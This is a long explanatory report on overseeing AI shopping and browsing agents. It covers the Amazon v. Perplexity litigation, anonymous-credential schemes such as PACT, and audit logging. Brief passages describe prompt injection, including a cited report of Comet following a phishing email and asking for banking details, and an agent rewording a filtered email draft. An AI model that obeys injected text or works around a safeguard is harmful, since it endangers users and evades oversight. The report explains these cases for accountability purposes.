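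On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity from using AI agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's shop while the case went on. In her view, the Assistant had permission from customers but not from Amazon, and Perplexity needed Amazon's. She relied heavily on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held a company liable because it kept using Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the account owners had consented.

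Chesney seemed uneasy about the result. At the hearing she had said that "people ought to be allowed to bring these kinds of shopping assistants in", but that she was "kind of stuck" with a very broad law. Perplexity appealed the day after the ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit put the injunction on hold before it took effect.

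### Who "accessed" Amazon

The appeal turned on how the Assistant works. Suppose a buyer asks it to find a quiet kettle on Amazon for under £40. EFF's brief and Perplexity's own account describe roughly these steps:

1. The buyer opens Amazon in Comet, signs in if necessary, switches on the Assistant and types the request.
2. The browser, which runs on the buyer's computer, requests a page from Amazon, sending the buyer's cookies as usual, and displays it.
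3. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the displayed page, or copies its code, and sends this to Perplexity's servers.
4. An AI system on those servers works out what to do next and sends back an instruction, such as to click on the second kettle.
5. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, and the browser sends the resulting request to Amazon.

The last three steps repeat until the buyer approves the purchase. Perplexity's servers determine the clicks, but every request reaches Amazon from the buyer's own computer. Amazon's expert witness conceded that Perplexity sent no requests directly to Amazon.

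A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the judges took "access" in its technical sense of entering a computer system. They found that Perplexity didn't communicate directly with Amazon's servers. They also ruled that Perplexity hadn't used the Assistant to get in, because the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person," wrote Judge Milan Smith. The user was therefore the one who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

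Calling the Assistant a tool doesn't settle whose tool it is, since both the user and Perplexity direct it. The judges decided the point by the route the requests took. They held that Perplexity didn't enter Amazon's servers merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that they distinguished *Power Ventures* because that company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. The claim under California law failed for the same reason, although that law defines access more broadly.

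The judges also worried that, under Amazon's theory, Perplexity's users might have committed a crime by helping it break into Amazon. Courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour, and WSGR, a law firm that quotes the opinion at length, notes that the panel applied this rule even though Amazon's suit was civil. The panel found Amazon's evidence of harm to customers weak and abstract, and its security concerns unconvincing. Smith wrote that blocking the Assistant would leave consumers with less choice and "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

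EFF welcomed the decision as legally and technically correct. Amazon asked for a rehearing before eleven of the court's judges, and the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

### What the ruling leaves open

The panel was assessing whether Amazon was likely to win under two laws, based on the evidence so far. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," Smith wrote. The panel left open tort claims, which cover wrongs such as interfering with someone's property or contracts. In a footnote, it added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

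Those terms could matter a great deal. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, points to hiQ Labs, a company that collected public LinkedIn profiles. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that this wasn't unauthorised access under the CFAA. The trial court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. Amazon can't rely on its terms as directly, because it has acknowledged that its Conditions of Use bind its customers and not Perplexity.

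On 21 September, around the time it blocked Meta's agent, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. If the accusation concerns which computers contact Amazon, it challenges the fact that decided the appeal.

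Remote agents are the largest gap in the ruling. Their operators' computers contact the shop, so a court could well find that the operator accessed it. The operator would then have to show that it was authorised. The panel distinguished *Power Ventures* without overruling it, so a customer's permission might not be enough once the shop has told the operator to stop. Cooley and Ropes & Gray both warn that a court could also rule differently on an agent with more autonomy.

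WSGR advises companies that run agents to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents use. That is sensible legal advice, but it could widen the observability gap by favouring local agents, which services find hardest to detect.

### Where an agent stops resembling a browser

Amazon made its strongest argument against the analogy with an ordinary browser in its request for a rehearing. According to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, Amazon argued that when a user tells Comet to "order paper towels" without naming a shop, Perplexity's software chooses Amazon, uses the customer's stored login and clicks through the secured pages. "Perplexity made all the decisions and took all the actions," Amazon wrote. If Perplexity's description is accurate, that overlooks the user's approval of the purchase. But the example does differ from ordinary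 browsing, where the user chooses which shop to visit.

How well the tool analogy holds depends on the user's instruction. Someone who asks for a particular kettle from Amazon has made nearly every choice that matters, and the agent only saves them some clicking. Someone who asks just for paper towels leaves the agent to choose the shop, the brand and perhaps the price. An always-on agent told to keep the cupboard full may also decide when to buy. Amazon's log could look much the same in all three cases.

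An agent can also make mistakes that a browser can't, so a user who authorises an agent hasn't necessarily authorised everything it does. In an attack called prompt injection, a web page or email contains text that the agent mistakes for its user's instructions. A browser would only display that text. Kaba cited a report that Comet would read an obvious phishing email, open the malicious website and ask the user for their banking details.

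Amazon's own software shows how such mistakes can affect other people. Amazon's Buy for Me agent buys from other companies' websites, and Perplexity accused Amazon of hypocrisy for listing those companies' goods without asking. According to a Bloomberg investigation recounted by DoNews, Amazon listed a stationery seller's small stress balls as a larger size that she didn't stock. Customers who received the small ones asked her for refunds, and she had to explain that Amazon's AI was at fault.

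Speed and parallel browsing are weaker objections to the analogy, because a shop can limit how many requests any customer makes, even if it doesn't know that software is involved.

For oversight, the most important difference is what the operator receives. Safari can fill in an address without sending Apple a picture of the page, but Comet's agent needs to send Perplexity screenshots or copies of pages to work. Perplexity says it deletes these automatically within 30 days. Until then, it may hold the best evidence of what the agent saw and did next. The user, whom the court treats as the visitor, may have no record of why the agent chose a particular product.

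### Whether agents should carry labels anyway

A court can find that the law doesn't forbid a practice without finding that the practice is good policy. Chesney thought the law probably did forbid the Assistant but doubted that it should. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the Ninth Circuit's ruling as a better precedent than the one it replaced. In comments on the same post, the law professor Eric Goldman sees no easy answer. If websites can enforce every restriction they write, people may break the law by using the wrong software for ordinary errands. But Amazon had stated its wishes clearly, and website owners need some legal power to keep hostile visitors out, though Goldman expects them to claim more than they need.

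Goldman also asks how the ruling affects users. If they are the ones who access Amazon, Amazon might bring claims against them instead. The browser analogy protects the company that built the agent partly by making the user responsible for what the agent does, including choices the user never saw.

Amazon's letter demanded that Perplexity identify its agent and respect Amazon's decisions about what agents may do in the shop. When Perplexity and EFF argue about competition, they are mostly objecting to the second demand. A legislature could separate the two demands by requiring agents to identify themselves and forbidding large shops from turning away a customer's agent merely for being an agent. Amazon could then correct its advertising counts and check whether agents' orders go wrong more often, and Comet's users could keep using it to shop there.

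This compromise wouldn't work for ProPublica's reporters, who needed Amazon to treat their program as an ordinary customer, so the rule would need an exception for testing. A blind customer who relies on an agent to get through a badly designed checkout would also have to tell the shop about the agent on every visit, and a shop can already learn more than it needs to know from how people browse.

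## The view that good conduct matters, not identity

A shop can stop an agent from trying 10,000 stolen passwords by limiting how many attempts each visitor can make. It doesn't need to know whose agent it is, or even that it is an agent. Mozilla, the company behind the Firefox browser, bases a third view on this observation in *PACT*, a technical article it published in June 2026. Spam, password attacks and floods of requests do harm because software can produce them in volumes that people can't. Mozilla argues that if a site knew every visitor was under a limit of the site's choosing, it wouldn't need to know who they were or what software they used.

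Sites find it increasingly hard to enforce such a limit. Browsers now hide much of the information sites once relied on to tell visitors apart, and AI systems solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out, faster and more reliably than people. Many sites therefore ask for an email address or a login, or tell visitors to switch off their VPN. People who protect their privacy most carefully get the worst treatment, and a site that can't tell one person's agent from an abusive bot tends to block both.

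### Decentralised, anonymous, accountable

Cloudflare, which also promotes signed identification through Web Bot Auth, described the difficulty in April 2026 as a trilemma. It said the designers of a system that governs access to websites have to "pick two" of decentralisation, anonymity and accountability.

The web is decentralised and anonymous by default. Anyone can visit a site with any software, and a blocked visitor can return under a new identity. If visitors log in, the site can hold them to account, but they are no longer anonymous. Cloudflare knows of no widely deployed system that offers the same party both anonymity and accountability, and it thinks combining them probably requires rules and someone to enforce them.

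Cloudflare's examples don't fit its scheme very well. It cites "Log in with" buttons as decentralised and accountable, though these logins usually go through a handful of large companies. Its closest precedent for anonymous accountability is the web's certificate system, in which independent authorities vouch for websites' keys and face consequences if they break the rules, but the websites in that system have names. Cloudflare also ends by calling for all three properties together, in a web that is private, open and accountable.

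Anonymity is compatible with accountability if accountability only means that a client which misbehaves loses access, because cryptography can provide that without identifying the client. It does not allow the stronger kind of accountability, in which someone can find the culprit and make them pay for the damage.

Decentralisation makes this weaker kind of accountability harder, but not impossible. Losing access is no punishment if a client can easily start again, so somebody has to limit how often clients can do so. Several independent organisations can set these limits, but an attacker may get a fresh start from each one, so a site that trusts twenty of them could give one attacker twenty chances. Designers can therefore have some of all three properties, but strengthening one usually weakens another.

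### A token that nobody can trace

The cryptography began with Privacy Pass, a 2018 protocol first used to reduce CAPTCHAs for people on Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses. A user passes an issuer's check once, such as a CAPTCHA, and receives tokens to use on websites later. Cloudflare's network handles billions of these tokens a day, mostly for services that hide their users' network addresses.

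The issuer has to sign each token without seeing it, which it does with a blind signature. One version uses RSA, so the small key from the signed request for the kettle page works here too. The public key is 3 and 33, and the private key is 7.

1. The browser picks a random number as its token, 5, and another to hide it, 2. It multiplies 5 by 2³, which gives 40, divides by 33 and sends the issuer the remainder, 7.
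2. The issuer checks that the user has solved the CAPTCHA and signs the 7. It raises 7 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 28.
3. The browser divides 28 by its hiding number, 2. The result, 14, is a valid signature on 5. This works because signing undoes cubing, so the 2³ that went in comes out as a plain 2.
4. Later, the browser gives a website the token 5 and the signature 14. The website raises 14 to the power of 3, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches. It records the token as spent, so nobody can use it there again.

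The issuer saw 7 and 28, while the website saw 5 and 14. They can't match the two visits even if they compare records, because other tokens could also have produced the 7, such as a token of 13 with a hiding number of 4.

For the same reason, an issuer can't take tokens back from one client. Suppose a client receives 100 tokens and starts attacking sites after using two. The issuer can't tell which unused tokens are the other 98, so it can only cancel everyone's or wait. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Yun and Wood, 2025) describes a credential that a client can use many times without anyone linking the uses. The client then doesn't have to collect a token for every visit, but the number of uses is still fixed in advance.

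### A counter that the site can change but not read

Anonymous Credit Tokens replace the batch with a single credential that contains a hidden balance. To enter a site, the client gives up the credential and proves that its balance is at least the amount required, without revealing the balance. The site then returns a new credential, with a higher balance if the site's operator approves of the client's behavior and a lower one if not.

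The credential stores the balance in a form that lets the site change it without seeing it. Roughly speaking, the balance *b* is stored in a number of the form *gᵇ* × *hʳ*, where *g* and *h* are public and *r* is a random secret that only the client knows. If the site multiplies this number by *g*⁵, the hidden balance rises by five, because *gᵇ* × *g*⁵ = *gᵇ*⁺⁵. As with RSA, the arithmetic uses remainders of very large numbers, so the site can't work backwards to *b*.

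*Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ACT* (2026) explains that each use consumes the credential, so a client can't use one credential in several places at once, and a site can shut a client out by declining to return a new one. In *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration*, Schlesinger told the IETF that Cloudflare and Google were exploring these tokens as a way to limit requests from AI agents.

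### One agent's visit under PACT

A first-time visitor has no balance yet, and the site has no reason to give them one. Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) solve this by letting other sites vouch for the visitor. An organisation that already knows the visitor, called an Anchor, gives them an Endorsement, a single-use token in the style of Privacy Pass. The Endorsement is valuable because it rests on something attackers can't easily obtain by the thousand, such as a paid subscription, a phone number or an established account. The site's Moderator, which may be the site itself or an outside company, decides which Anchors to trust and exchanges the visitor's Endorsement for a Credential, which holds the hidden balance.

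Suppose the kettle buyer subscribes to a VPN and uses a local agent, which can present the buyer's own Credentials. The shop acts as its own Moderator and trusts four Anchors: the VPN provider, a newspaper, a bank and a phone company. Each gives its customers one Endorsement a month.

1. On 1 December, the VPN provider gives the buyer's browser an Endorsement.
2. On 5 December, the agent opens the shop's website, which asks for a Credential. The browser has none, so it spends the Endorsement. It proves that one of the four Anchors issued it, without showing which, and receives a Credential with a balance of 30.
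3. The shop charges 10 points for every ten pages. The agent opens 20 pages, so the browser proves twice that its balance is at least 10. The balance falls to 10.
4. The agent orders a kettle. The shop takes this as a good sign and adds 20 points, which brings the balance back to 30. The shop knows that it added 20, but not the total.

If the agent had started trying other people's passwords, the shop could have kept the Credential and returned nothing. The buyer would then have needed another Endorsement or a CAPTCHA even to shop without the agent, because buyer and agent share the Credential. In *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026) intend the user to bear the consequences of what the agent does without the shop learning who the user is. The shop also can't tell from the Credential whether the agent or the buyer is browsing.

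The agent's operator could instead become an Anchor and vouch for its own agents. This probably suits remote agents better, since a user's Credentials normally stay in the user's browser. Each shop would decide whether to accept that operator's Endorsements. A shop could also group Anchors for agents separately and give agents different terms from people.

Not knowing which Anchor vouched for a visitor limits the shop. It can't give the bank's customers a higher opening balance than the newspaper's readers, because the balance would reveal the Anchor, so Mozilla expects shops to set it low enough for the least reliable Anchor they trust. An attacker who is a customer of all four Anchors can also collect four Credentials. Schlesinger and colleagues calculate that if a client can make *X* requests before the site shuts it out, and holds *E* Endorsements, it can make *X* × *E* requests in total.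 In this example, the attacker can request 30 × 4, or 120, pages.

The user's anonymity has limits too. Every proof gives the shop one yes-or-no answer, and a dishonest shop could give each customer a different balance and keep asking. Ten well-chosen questions are enough to tell 1,024 customers apart. Schlesinger and colleagues therefore want browsers to limit how often they answer during a visit. PACT also doesn't hide the user's network address or the timing of a visit, and either can help identify someone.

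### Why its designers reject device attestation

A simpler approach would be to decide whether to trust a user by checking their device. With device attestation, manufacturers can build secret keys into hardware and use them to sign statements about the software that is running. A site could then admit only unmodified copies of approved browsers on approved devices, which are hard for an attacker to obtain in bulk.

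Google proposed roughly this in Web Environment Integrity, a plan to certify the browser, the operating system and the device. In Mozilla's view, users would have lost control both to whoever approved devices and operating systems and to websites, which could have turned away any browser they disliked. Google abandoned the plan in 2023 after a public outcry.

Apple's Private Access Tokens, introduced in 2022, are harder to dismiss. They grew out of work by several companies, including an early draft, *Private Access Tokens* (Hendrickson, Iyengar and colleagues, 2021), written by people at Google, Fastly, Apple and Cloudflare. An Apple device receives a limited supply of Privacy Pass tokens, and websites can't link the visits on which it uses them. Mozilla credits the system with showing that rate limits work and can protect privacy, but objects that a token also reveals to the site that its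 holder has a device under Apple's control. A participant in a standards review, recorded in W3C TAG's *Private Proof API*, made a similar point about one-bit signals in general. One bit "could mean anything", and in Apple's case it meant that a person had bought an Apple device.

Cloudflare proposes judging any such system by whether anyone, anywhere, can build their own device and browser, run any operating system and still get access to the web. If attestation from particular manufacturers becomes the only signal that works, it says, "we should stop". This matters for agents because many of them are new or home-made software that no manufacturer has approved. But attestation would also have let a site identify the browser, and PACT's designers chose to give up that information. Attesting to the software on an operator's servers raises different issues, since it doesn't restrict what people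 may run on their own devices.

### A version for bots

PACT is mainly meant to spare people friction. Anonymous Bot Authentication, a July 2026 draft by Rescorla and Barnes, adapts the same mechanism for bots as an alternative to signatures that name each bot's operator.

In their system, a bot registers with an Anchor, which checks it against a published policy. The Anchor might verify that the operator is a registered company, or it might charge $100. The bot can then prove to any site that it belongs to this Anchor's group. If the group has 500 members, the site can tell only that one of the 500 is visiting. Each proof includes a code that stays the same for one bot on one site during a set period, so the bot can't get a second Credential by registering with the site twice. The code is different on every site, so sites can't use it to link a bot's visits.

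Unlike Mozilla's proposal, Rescorla and Barnes's normally lets the site see which Anchor vouched for the visitor. A site could therefore allow 5,000 requests from bots whose Anchor vets search engines and 50 from bots whose Anchor only charges a fee. This makes the bot slightly less anonymous, because the site knows it is one of that Anchor's members.

The design partly addresses the worry about Consumer Reports' price-checking bot. A shop couldn't single out the bot from the other members of its group, although the shop could still show all authenticated bots a different price from the one people see. A student's small agent could also join without the traffic that Cloudflare's list requires, if some Anchor offered terms the student could meet.

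Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that the system doesn't let sites allow or ban particular bots, and that it doesn't support auditing what bots do. They say they left these features out intentionally, because any control that depends on knowing who the abusive party is conflicts with anonymity. They also warn that two bots that visit different sites can pool their allowances, and that password attacks become harder to detect.

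### From announcement to drafts

Trouton (2025), of Google, proposed PACT in December for discussion in the anti-fraud group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for browsers. Cloudflare hosted a workshop in London the following May. According to Schlesinger (2026), participants felt that AI agents in browsers "are user agents" and that the design should cover them, much as Perplexity argued about Comet. *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* (Constantin, 2026) reported the public announcement on 22 June.

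Engineers from Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare have since written the design up for the IETF under the name MoLE. Their first drafts, dated 6 July, describe the roles and messages in detail but leave large parts open. *MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) does not yet settle how a site should state its price and test in a request for a Credential, or how Anchors and Moderators should replace their keys. In late August, no IETF group had yet adopted the drafts.

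Manic (2026) confirmed on 31 July, in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet*, that nobody could use PACT, and no deployment has been reported since. Privacy Pass shows that blind tokens work at a very large scale, but usually among a few parties that agreed in advance who would issue and accept them. PACT has not yet shown that they work among parties without such an agreement.

### Who gets to vouch

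ai.rud.is (2026), a blog whose author scans the internet for security research, accepts most of the cryptography and attacks the politics. Whoever issues tokens decides who counts as legitimate, and the people they turn away have no say. The blog expects a few large companies to end up in this role, because Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare already have the accounts and the infrastructure.

Mozilla replies that any site can become an Anchor, each Moderator chooses which Anchors to trust, and each site chooses its Moderator. A new Anchor doesn't need general approval, but it does need Moderators to risk trusting it, and they can't see which Anchor let an abusive visitor in. Mozilla admits that this could lead sites to prefer safe choices and could create new gatekeepers.

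It proposes to let Moderators measure each Anchor's record without exposing individual visitors. A browser would split its report into two random-looking numbers and send them to separate organisations. To report one abusive visit, it might send 64 to one and −63 to the other. Neither organisation can learn anything from its number alone, but each adds up the numbers it receives, and the two sums together give the total for that Anchor. The July architecture draft has only a placeholder for this mechanism, although the promise of openness depends on it.

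The blog also predicts a "ratchet". At first a token only spares its holder a CAPTCHA. As more visitors carry tokens, sites grow more suspicious of those who don't, until a visitor without one can hardly get in, though nobody decided on that rule. People with unusual browsers or old devices would suffer, as would Tor users, archives and researchers whose internet scanners have no phone number or newspaper subscription to qualify for a token.

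Mozilla answers that a visitor without an Endorsement can still solve a CAPTCHA or log in, so nobody would be worse off than today. This seems to conflict with its own claim that bots now solve CAPTCHAs better than people, because a site that believes the claim has little reason to keep offering them. The July drafts contain a better safeguard. When a site doesn't strictly require a Credential, browsers should sometimes refuse at random to show one, so that sites stay used to visitors without them. That would slow the move toward requiring Credentials, but it can't help once a site makes them compulsory. Anonymous Bot Authentication offers crawlers a way to get access, provided that sites accept the Anchors that vouch for them.

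Token farming is the objection most relevant to abuse. If an Endorsement is worth something, people will sell theirs. In the kettle example, an attacker with 10,000 stolen passwords to try, one per page, needs 334 Endorsements, because each one covers 30 pages. At £1 each, they would cost £334, which the attacker might gladly pay. The shop could cut the opening balance to three pages, which would raise the number to 3,334, but honest newcomers would then run out after three pages too. According to the blog, sites will probably fall back on attested hardware, since a phone with a built-in key is harder to fake than an account. Mozilla rejects that outcome, but a design that lets every Moderator choose its Anchors can't stop a Moderator from choosing only device makers.

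### What one bit leaves for an overseer

Mozilla wants a Credential to reveal little more than whether the visitor is under the site's limit. This is useful to a shop under attack, but an investigator could not use it to answer any of their questions about an agent, as the table shows.

| What comes with the request | Is it an agent? | Who operates it? | Whom does it act for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth signature | Very likely | The holder of the key | Unknown |
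| The user's own PACT Credential | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| PACT Credential from an Anchor for agents | Yes, if the shop keeps these Anchors separate | Unknown, unless the group has only one Anchor | Unknown |
| Anonymous Bot Authentication | Yes, if the Anchor vouches only for bots | One of the Anchor's members | Unknown |

Credentials wouldn't help a consumer authority find out how many people gave up on a shop's cancellation page. They can't show which visits came from agents or how many people were involved. A thousand unlinkable visits might come from a thousand customers or from agents acting for only forty. The shop would still have its ordinary log, with all the weaknesses that agents introduce.

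An investigator who starts from a harmful request wouldn't get the domain name that a signature provides. PACT's designers want visits to stay unlinkable even if Anchors and Moderators work together, so a court that ordered both to hand over everything couldn't match an Endorsement to the visit it was used for. Many harms also don't involve many requests. An agent that orders the wrong medicine once, or is misled by a single malicious web page, stays well under any rate limit.

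Anonymity helps overseers who test services from the outside. A reporter's program with an ordinary user's Credential would look to Amazon like any other customer, which is what ProPublica needed in 2016. A regulator could also, in principle, use the method for scoring Anchors to learn what share of a shop's visits came through Anchors for agents, without identifying any visitors. Mozilla proposes the method only for judging whether an Anchor's users behave well.

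## The view that oversight should rest on records of actions

On a fourth view of oversight, a reliable record of what an agent did matters more than the credentials it presents to a service. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company's agent that looks up some customer records, drafts an email and sends it. The next day, the recipient reports that the email contained information they shouldn't have seen. The paper asks what happened, whether the agent complied with the company's policy, and who or what was responsible. A signed request can show whose agent it was, and an anonymous credential can show that it stayed under a rate limit, but neither is enough to answer these questions.

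Designers can make an AI agent record its activities automatically, according to *Governing AI Agents* (2025). In this respect, an agent is easier to hold to account than a person, who won't write down every page they looked at while shopping. Deciding who should keep the record is harder. The operator sees nearly everything the agent does, but it also has the most to lose if the record shows a mistake. Some proposals therefore leave the record with the operator, while others involve outsiders in keeping it.

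### What a useful entry contains

In the earlier chain, company A's assistant passed the kettle purchase to company B's shopping agent, which used a cloud browser from company C. An entry for the order in B's log might look like this.

| Field | Entry | What an investigator can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 December 2026, 10:04 UTC | Whether the agent acted before its authority ran out |
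| Instruction | "Find a quiet kettle for under £40 and buy it" | What the agent was trying to do |
| Authority | One kettle, at most £40, before midnight; buyer approved at 10:03 | Whether it was allowed to |
| Tool call | Place order at shop.example: one kettle, £39 | What exactly it did |
| Result | Shop accepted the order | Whether the action took effect |
| Hand-over | Task came from A's assistant; order went through C's browser | Whose records to ask for next |

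Many logs record an action without enough detail to reconstruct it. An entry that reads "database query", without the query or the data returned, shows only that a query ran. Nian and colleagues measure the share of relevant actions that appear in the log separately from the share of necessary details recorded for each action.

A missing field can hinder oversight more than missing lines. Suppose B requires the buyer to approve every order, but its log has no field for approvals. Even if the log lists 10,000 orders, nobody can tell from it whether any of them complied. Nian and colleagues call such a rule undecidable from the record, which does not mean that the agent broke it.

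Failed attempts belong in the log too. In the email case, a filter might have blocked the agent's first draft before the agent reworded it and an employee approved the second version. If the log contains only the email that went out, an investigator can't tell a routine message from one that got past a safeguard on the second try.

### What the operator should keep, and for how long

Chan and colleagues, whose 2024 paper also proposed agent identifiers, suggested that both operators and services keep activity logs. The operator's log may be more useful for understanding how a service affects the agent's overall behaviour, while the service's log may reveal more about the service's own impact. They suggested matching the amount of detail to the risk. A summary or a sample might be enough for ordinary errands, but a regulator might want a full record of an agent in a high-risk setting.

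They also argued for keeping some logs long after an agent has finished. For example, an agent that screens job applicants could favour one group slightly in every round, and the pattern might become visible only after years of hiring.

Their other proposal is real-time monitoring, in which software checks each action as it happens and can stop it or ask the user to confirm it, much as a bank holds a suspicious payment. This doesn't require anyone to store a log. It works well for clear rules such as a spending limit, but is weaker against harm that nobody recognises at the time or that is visible only across many agents. For example, one agent raising a seller's prices may look normal unless the monitor also covers competitors' agents that are raising theirs in step. Without stored logs, an investigator who arrives a month later also has no record from the monitoring to examine.

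Privacy is the most serious objection to keeping more records. The operator may already know more about the kettle buyer than any shop does. Chan and colleagues warn that information about agents could amount to information about their users, and that governments or operators could use it for surveillance. They would give most overseers only totals and let some see individual records without names. Very few overseers would see records that identify people, and only after showing a compelling need.

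Businesses also worry that an agent's log can reveal which suppliers they are considering, what they are willing to pay and what they plan to launch. Some therefore buy AI services on the condition that the provider keeps no record. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* reports that when eligible companies build on OpenAI's models through its programming interface, OpenAI doesn't retain prompts or answers after processing them, except for images it flags as possible child sexual abuse material. An investigator must then rely entirely on whatever records the company running the agent has kept. OpenAI is also developing automated checks that would report possible misuse without revealing the content. These could alert someone to a problem but couldn't show a court what an agent ordered.

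Nian and colleagues suggest recording selectively, blacking out sensitive details and encrypting the rest. They acknowledge that they haven't established which of these methods leave enough detail for an audit.

### What current tools leave out

Most companies that run agents already use monitoring software, which records each agent's steps in a trace so that engineers can find faults. Nian and colleagues compared eleven earlier works, including safety tests, systems that block dangerous actions, audit frameworks and a survey of 17 monitoring tools. None of them covered everything an audit needs. The tools often omitted or barely recorded retries, approvals and hand-overs between agents. Only two of the eleven works offered any protection against someone secretly altering the record.

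In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) reviewed the official documentation of eleven tracing tools as of June 2026 and found none that made its stored traces tamper-evident, so an administrator could change or delete a line without detection. He was arguing for his own system, but anyone can check the documentation.

Nian and colleagues also scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and found 617 security problems. A program can have security holes and still keep a good log, so this figure is limited evidence about the quality of records. They examined no commercial products, and large operators may have better internal records than public code or documentation suggests.

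Delay and false alarms seem to be weak excuses for the gaps. Nian and colleagues tested their own software, which checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, compared with the one to 30 seconds that a model typically takes to respond, and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls. These figures don't include the cost of storing the records or paying people to read them. The software also recorded which agent made a call but not the full chain of companies behind it, so the kettle investigator would still have trouble tracing the chain from B back to A.

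### What companies publish from their records

Operators' records are already the basis for most of what the public knows about how people use AI. Companies publish totals from private conversations, which is roughly the most restricted kind of access that Chan and colleagues proposed. In 2026 Anthropic went further and let three outside groups design their own studies of its AI system, Claude. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the pilot, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the method in detail:

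1. The researchers write questions to ask about every conversation, such as what task the user is working on.
2. They try out the questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations, where they can compare the answers with the text.
3. Anthropic draws a random sample of about 250,000 conversations with Claude. Claude reads each one and answers the questions.
4. The system counts the answers to multiple-choice questions and groups similar answers to open ones. Claude writes a short description of each group.
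5. The system drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. Anthropic's staff review the remaining groups, and the researchers receive descriptions and counts but never a conversation.

A team at Stanford University found that more than half of the conversations involved people giving Claude consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters of them, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports a similar division of labour in about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. This division supports Perplexity's description of an agent as a tool, at least for programming, where people usually know what they want.

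The researchers had to trust Claude's reading of the conversations. Anthropic warns that if a question demands an answer, Claude will give one even when there is little evidence. For example, if asked about users' attitudes to running, it might conclude that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes exercise. Questions that worked on WildChat sometimes produced misleading groups on users' conversations with Claude, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Anthropic's staff removed one question from a University of Oxford team's results because they strongly suspected that its wording had misled Claude, but nobody outside the company can find out how many subtler errors remain.

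Outsiders also can't see what Anthropic removed. It withheld or edited groups that described how users got around its safeguards, which made up 3% to 4.3% of conversations in each study. It told the researchers which groups it had changed and why, but its staff made the final decision. The sample left out customers on business plans and companies that build their own agents on Claude, whose agents may well take the most consequential actions.

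Privacy specialists at Imperial College London, hired by Anthropic, tried to identify users from the results and failed. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), this audit doesn't rule out leaks from published summaries, because the specialists didn't consider a strong enough attacker. A Google study of image generation, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), instead used differential privacy, which adds random noise to the results so that they come out almost the same whether or not any one person's data is included. The privacy guarantee is mathematical, but the noise makes it harder to study rare events, which may matter most to an overseer.

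OpenAI regularly publishes figures on ChatGPT. Its *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, covers messages sent up to September from accounts that individuals manage. It leaves out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. It counts messages, so a request that sends an agent to sixty pages about kettles would count once.

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied the use of Codex. Automated classifiers sorted requests by type and estimated how long each task would take an experienced person, and the researchers read none of the messages. The number of weekly users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who requested at least one task estimated to take more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold, and more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each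 week. The researchers conclude that counts of users and messages may become less informative as agents spread.

They checked one classifier against the job titles of a small sample of OpenAI employees. It labelled more than 90% of the engineers as developers, but they describe OpenAI as unrepresentative of ordinary workplaces. All six authors worked for OpenAI as employees or paid contractors, and The Next Web points out that every statistic comes from a company with a financial interest in the product. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo interviewed the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel, who said of the companies' usage reports that "there is no independent source to corroborate it". Reuel helps lead the AI Observatory, which collects and analyses real AI conversations on a public platform.

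Studies like Anthropic's could recover some of what services have lost. A consumer authority could have Claude check every conversation in which someone tried to cancel a subscription, to see whether the agent succeeded and how many steps it took. The combined answers might reveal a bad cancellation process even when the company's log shows only successful cancellations. They couldn't settle one customer's dispute, because the method deliberately discards individual records.

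### A log that reveals changes

To settle a dispute, an investigator needs the original entries and some assurance that the operator hasn't altered them. A hash chain provides part of that assurance. The operator's software computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry's text and the previous fingerprint, so every fingerprint depends on all earlier entries.

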